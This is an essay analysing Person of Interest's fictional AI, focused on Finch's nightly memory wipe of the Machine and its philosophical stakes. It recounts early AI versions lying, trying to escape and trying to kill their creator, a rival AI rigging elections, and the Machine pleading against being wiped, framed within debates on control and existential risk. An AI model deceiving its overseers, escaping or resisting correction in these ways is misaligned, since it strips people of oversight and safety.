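Root later adds defences to the Machine that it can use only with Finch's permission. By ".exe", the next-to-last episode, Finch has obtained a virus that will destroy both the Machine and Samaritan, a rival AI under Greer's protection. The virus needs a password spoken in Finch's voice. The Machine shows him a simulation of a world in which it never existed and Samaritan rules unopposed, which is a strong argument for activating the virus. It then reveals that it already knew the password and could have imitated his voice, but left the decision to him. Finch activates the virus.

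## Was the wipe a safeguard or a killing?

In ".exe", the Machine lets Finch decide whether to destroy it. Finch had not given it a choice in August 2006, when he erased its memory for the first time even though it had asked him not to.

### The first wipe

"Zero Day" only mentions that decision. "B.S.O.D.", which CBS broadcast on May 3, 2016, shows it in flashbacks. In them, the Machine has been running for more than four and a half years. According to Person of Interest Wiki, it asks Finch whether he has drunk his green tea, then mentions that it is the 25th anniversary of his father's death. Doux Reviews quotes Finch telling Ingram that he finds its growing intelligence "a little unsettling", and Ingram replying, "Spoken like a true parent."

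Finch plans to erase the Machine's memory every midnight, and Ingram fails to talk him out of it. Finch then asks Grace for advice. He can't tell her about the Machine, so he describes an employee with boundary issues, and she tells him to follow his "good heart", according to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Final Season Premiere Recap* (2016).

While Finch is writing the code, the Machine types questions on the screen that show it knows what the code is for. One of them, quoted in Tell-Tale TV's *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 1 Review* (2016), is "What is death?" It also asks how it will learn from its mistakes, continue to grow and remember him. SpoilerTV's reviewer of "B.S.O.D." (2016) was fascinated that the Machine does nothing except ask, because an earlier version of it had overwritten the code Finch wrote to destroy it.

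At midnight, Finch goes ahead with the wipe. Seconds later, he begs the Machine to say something. It says hello and asks whether he is its administrator.

Tell-Tale TV attributes Finch's immediate regret to the wipe's likeness to his father's Alzheimer's disease. Finch had tried to do something about the disease when he was young. In MetaFilter's recap of "Aletheia", he takes his father to a care home in 1979 and tells him about a memory circuit he has made, describing it as more of a friend than a machine and saying it will one day help and protect him. By October 1980, his father no longer recognised him. The critic Alan Sepinwall called the connection "a gut punch" in Uproxx's *Person of Interest starts final season with Team Machine on the run*.

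### Finch's case

Finch's argument for the wipe, put together from several episodes, runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that keeps its memories develops attachments and aims of its own.
2. Those aims may turn it against people.
3. If they do, nobody will be able to undo the mistake.
4. So its maker must stop it from growing.

The main evidence for the second premise comes from the fourth-season episode "Prophets", which reveals that the Machine is the 43rd version Finch built. Person of Interest Wiki's *Flashbacks (Season 4)* dates three of the failed versions to late 2001. On October 13, Finch is teaching a version about morality when he notices a line of code he didn't write. The program tells him the administrator added it, and he shuts it down for lying. On November 29, another version locks Ingram out and tries to escape through his laptop. Finch can't stop it with commands, so he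 unplugs it.

The third and worst failure comes on December 31, when Finch is comparing several versions and they try to destroy one another. According to TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5*, the last one overheats a server to start a fire, so that the gas in the fire-suppression system will suffocate him. He smashes the computer with a hammer. In the present, he says that only one version never tried to trick or kill him, and that he controlled even that one by putting it "in chains, bereft of voice or memory".

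Finch supports the third premise with an argument about speed. He tells Ingram in "B.S.O.D." that a computer that thought 100,000 times faster than the cleverest human would be a potential threat, and that "we'd be foolish to think we had the means to control it". In the speech, which Eclipse Magazine quotes at length, he says such a system could make people extinct if it ever saw them as a threat. He calls letting the Machine outgrow its programming an "existential risk", a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Finch doesn't have to show that the disaster is likely, because even a small chance of it can justify a severe restriction if nobody gets a second attempt.

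The failures in "Prophets" show that an AI of Finch's design can be dangerous, but not that memory makes it dangerous. Finch began work after the September 11 attacks and went through 42 versions by the end of the year, so none of them can have been more than four months old. One version lied to him during a lesson, and a midnight wipe would not have stopped it from lying. The 43rd version had kept its memories for years, and its worst known fault was that it paid too much attention to Finch.

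That comparison is a little unfair to him, since he destroyed every version that turned on him and only a well-behaved one could last. He also caught the version that lied by spotting a line of code, and one that hid its changes better would have looked just like the one he kept. This is a good reason to distrust the Machine despite its record, but a poor reason to erase its memory, because the nightly wipe would not remove a hidden aim in the core code.

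Finch's figure for speed also weakens his argument. At 100,000 times human speed, a system does about 274 years of human thinking in a day. He was talking about a hypothetical superintelligence, and the Machine may have been slower, but 24 hours is a very long time for the kind of mind he feared. If he couldn't accept even a small chance of extinction, he should have switched the Machine off. He wanted it to keep stopping terrorists, so he settled for restricting it.

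Ingram replies that somebody else may build such a system anyway. Samaritan later proves both men right. Another programmer, Arthur Claypool, built it, and nobody has restricted it. In "Prophets", it rigs an election for governor, kills the winner so that a man it can control takes office, and does the same in 57 other places.

### The version that had learned to care

Another objection is that Finch wiped the wrong machine. After the fire, he told Ingram that he would try once more and had to teach the next version to care about people. The teaching apparently worked. In a flashback in "If-Then-Else", he teaches the Machine chess, then warns it against treating the world as a chessboard, because no person is worth more than another.

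Whether the wipe endangered this achievement depends on where the Machine stored its concern for people. If the concern was in its memories, Finch risked returning the Machine to something like the first 42 versions every midnight. If it was in the core code, the wipe couldn't harm it, but Finch had less to fear from the memories, because the Machine would have kept caring about people as it grew. His best answer is that the Machine's concern for everyone was in the code and its special concern for him had developed in memory, so the wipe removed only the favouritism.

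Later events partly support Finch. According to the wiki, the chess game became part of the Machine's basic training material, and the Machine went on preventing murders for six years without remembering any of them. But in "SNAFU", the rebuilt Machine trusts its friends again only after Finch reminds it of the people they saved. Its trust in particular people depended on memory, so Finch's nightly wipe would also have removed its reasons for trusting him.

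### "You killed it every night"

In "Zero Day", Root accuses Finch of killing the Machine every night. Her accusation depends on the premises that memory makes a self and that the Machine had a self. Finch partly concedes the point when he says that the truth is "somewhere in the middle" between a life and a machine.

The English philosopher John Locke gave the first premise its classic form in 1694, in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same being at different times and places, and held that it is the same person as far back as its consciousness reaches. He distinguished the person from the "man", the living human body. He argued that someone who permanently forgets part of his life is still the same man who lived through it, but not the same person. He also thought that two consciousnesses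 sharing one body, one by day and the other by night, with no memories in common, would be two persons.

Locke's account fits Root's view well. It implies that the Machine was the same each morning but the person running on it was new. By the time Stanton uploaded her virus, Finch would have ended about 2,290 of these people.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid illustrated a well-known fault in this account in 1785. An old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. Under Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general and the boy are different people, which is a contradiction. Later philosophers repaired the rule by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. The Machine still doesn't survive the wipe under the repaired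 rule, because the chain breaks every midnight. But many of these philosophers also count character, skills and intentions toward identity, and the Machine keeps much of that in its core code.

Real cases of amnesia make it harder to call the wipe a killing. In 1985 a brain infection destroyed almost all of the British musician Clive Wearing's memories of his past and left him unable to form new ones. He filled diaries with entries saying he had just woken up for the first time. He could still play the piano, and he greeted his wife with joy whenever she came into the room. Hardly anyone would say that Wearing died in 1985 and a stranger took over his body. If somebody had caused his condition deliberately, a court would have treated it as a terrible injury, not murder.

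The series treats its own characters the same way. Finch kisses his father on the head when his father doesn't know who he is. Claypool has a brain tumour that is destroying his memory, but Finch still sees him as Arthur. Yet Eclipse Magazine describes the loss of the last memories as the father's "real death", years before his body died, and Finch may well have felt the same.

Wearing kept more than the Machine did, since he knew his wife and the Machine didn't know Finch. Even so, "injury" seems a better word than "killing" for each midnight wipe, provided there was somebody to injure. In the series finale, the Machine takes a gentler view than Root, telling its copy that "if even a single person remembers you, then maybe you never really die". By that standard it survived the first wipe, because Finch remembered it.

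### Was there anyone to kill?

io9, the science-fiction site whose recap of "Zero Day" appears on Gizmodo, took the typing office as proof that the Machine was alive and had a survival instinct. Keeping records is weak evidence of a self. A hospital preserves its patients' files overnight, and a system that wanted only to prevent murders would also want yesterday's notes, as Omohundro's argument predicts.

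The questions on the screen in 2006 are somewhat better evidence. Learning from its mistakes would help the Machine do its work, but remembering Finch wouldn't obviously help. But Finch had built the Machine to predict people, so even without feelings it might have chosen the same words, because it could have worked out that a plea about being forgotten would hurt him more than anything else on the anniversary of his father's death.

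A more convincing case comes from the end of the fourth season. The Machine is hiding from Samaritan in the national power grid, and it gives away its location to save Root and Finch. Samaritan then nearly destroys it. A system that cared only about surviving would have stayed hidden, and one that wanted to save as many people as possible probably would have too, unless it thought it needed Root and Finch for its work. The simplest explanation is that it was attached to them. That supports Root's argument, but it also confirms Finch's first premise, since he had worried about such attachments in 2006.

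Root also answers Finch's fear. In "B.S.O.D.", she tells him that he built something morally superior to people and wasn't comfortable with it, while she is comfortable with it "because it's a reflection of you". But Finch also built the other 42 versions of the Machine, and one of them tried to suffocate him.

Ingram objects to the wipe on narrower grounds. According to Person of Interest Wiki, he thought it cruel and told Finch that "memories make us who we are". His charge of cruelty doesn't depend on that claim about identity, which resembles Root's first premise, because people can be cruel to a dog whatever it remembers the next day. The charge assumes only that the Machine minded being wiped, and it behaved as if it did on the first night. If it could read Finch's code then, it could presumably do so every later evening and work out what would happen at midnight, though no recap mentions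 it pleading again.

### How the wipe ended

According to the wiki, Finch's regret was temporary and he kept arguing that the wipe was for the best. He left the wipe running for more than six years. It had stopped by "Prophets", in 2014, when he says that the Machine has its voice and memory back and that this terrifies him. It most likely stopped in May 2013, when his hidden virus set the Machine free.

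Finch changes his mind in 2015, when Samaritan has almost killed the Machine and he is trying to restart what is left. He wonders whether the Machine could have defended itself better if he had never wiped its memory. In *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S05E01*, Oshiro thinks Finch originally made the decision with care and now sees it as a mistake. The Machine had been free for almost a year when Samaritan came online, so the wipe didn't leave it helpless, but it had lost more than six years of experience.

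Finch swears not to repeat the mistake. The rebuilt Machine keeps its memory, archives the irrelevant numbers instead of deleting them, and answers questions from the team. In the third episode of the season, Root looks up a man the team has already met and immediately gets his picture and Social Security number.

Later that season, Finch closes the system again, so the team can no longer question it freely. *The Day the World Went Away*, Person of Interest Wiki's page on the tenth episode, opens with Root confronting him about a decision he made. According to TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 10*, she wants him to unleash the Machine, and he still has reservations but agrees to let it choose a voice. Finch now restricts who can use the Machine but lets it remember, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he brought back the wipe.

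### What makers and critics thought

At Comic-Con in 2013, a few months after the episode, Nolan said that Finch had "made a life" and then reduced it to a machine again by stopping its growth (Gizmodo, *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*). He added that growth is a defining part of life on Earth. Growth is not a very good test of life, because crystals and fires also grow. Nolan's charge is also milder than Root's, since a stunted creature is still alive. He had already said of Root that she occasionally shoots people "but she also has a point".

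Amy Acker, who plays Root, said the scene in which Root learns about the wipe moved her deeply. She imagines the Machine as a person when she acts, and says "you have to have it be alive for you". This explains why the scene works so well, but it doesn't show that the Machine is alive, since an actor could do the same for a character talking to a doll.

Most critics sided with Root. io9 described the wipe under the heading "Crimes Against AI" and compared Finch's treatment of the Machine with that of Ingram. The A.V. Club thought Root's talk of setting the Machine free now sounded less like "tinfoil-hat talk". Oshiro wrote in capitals that Finch had basically killed the Machine every day. The novelist Peter Watts (2015), in *Person of Interest*, called its nightly death a "surprisingly tragic revelation", though he admired the series for making a Machine that was awake and "not remotely like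 us".

One commenter at Doux Reviews called Finch's wipe "the everyday murder of his own child" and would have personally released the virus to stop it. Viewers who plainly defended Finch are hard to find. The closest is another commenter there, who was sure that he wanted to prevent a Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The site's reviewer, writing in 2013, found the Machine's interest in Finch creepy and treated the wipe as his solution to it. She was cool towards Root, comparing her to activists who break into laboratories to free diseased monkeys, though she thought freeing monkeys made more sense.

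The reviewers had good reason to pity the Machine, but "Zero Day" made pity easy by showing the harm the wipe did. Viewers had to wait until the fourth season to see an earlier version of the Machine try to kill Finch.

### Did it influence the AI debate?

Nolan said in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) that people talk to him about *Person of Interest* more than almost anything else he has made. But the AI researchers he mentions took their ideas from *Westworld*, the series about lifelike robots that he and Lisa Joy began in 2016. Its robots receive "reveries", small mannerisms tied to memories that the robots' owners believe have been erased. The robots recover their pasts through these reveries and become conscious. Nolan said he had spoken to people who were basing some of their work on the idea, and that he didn't know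 whether to feel alarmed or flattered.

The reveries resemble Thornhill's printouts, since in both series an artificial mind recovers a past that its makers tried to delete. Nolan had long been interested in the subject, and the film *Memento* grew out of a short story of his. But the resemblance doesn't show that the researchers knew "Zero Day". Some influence ran the other way, because Nolan sought out Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and credits them with some of the series' technical detail.

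The programmer Willison (2016), in *Tell me when to quit*, called *Person of Interest* "by far the smartest fictional depiction of artificial intelligence" he had seen. Neither he nor Semafor mentions "Zero Day" or names an AI researcher who has cited it.
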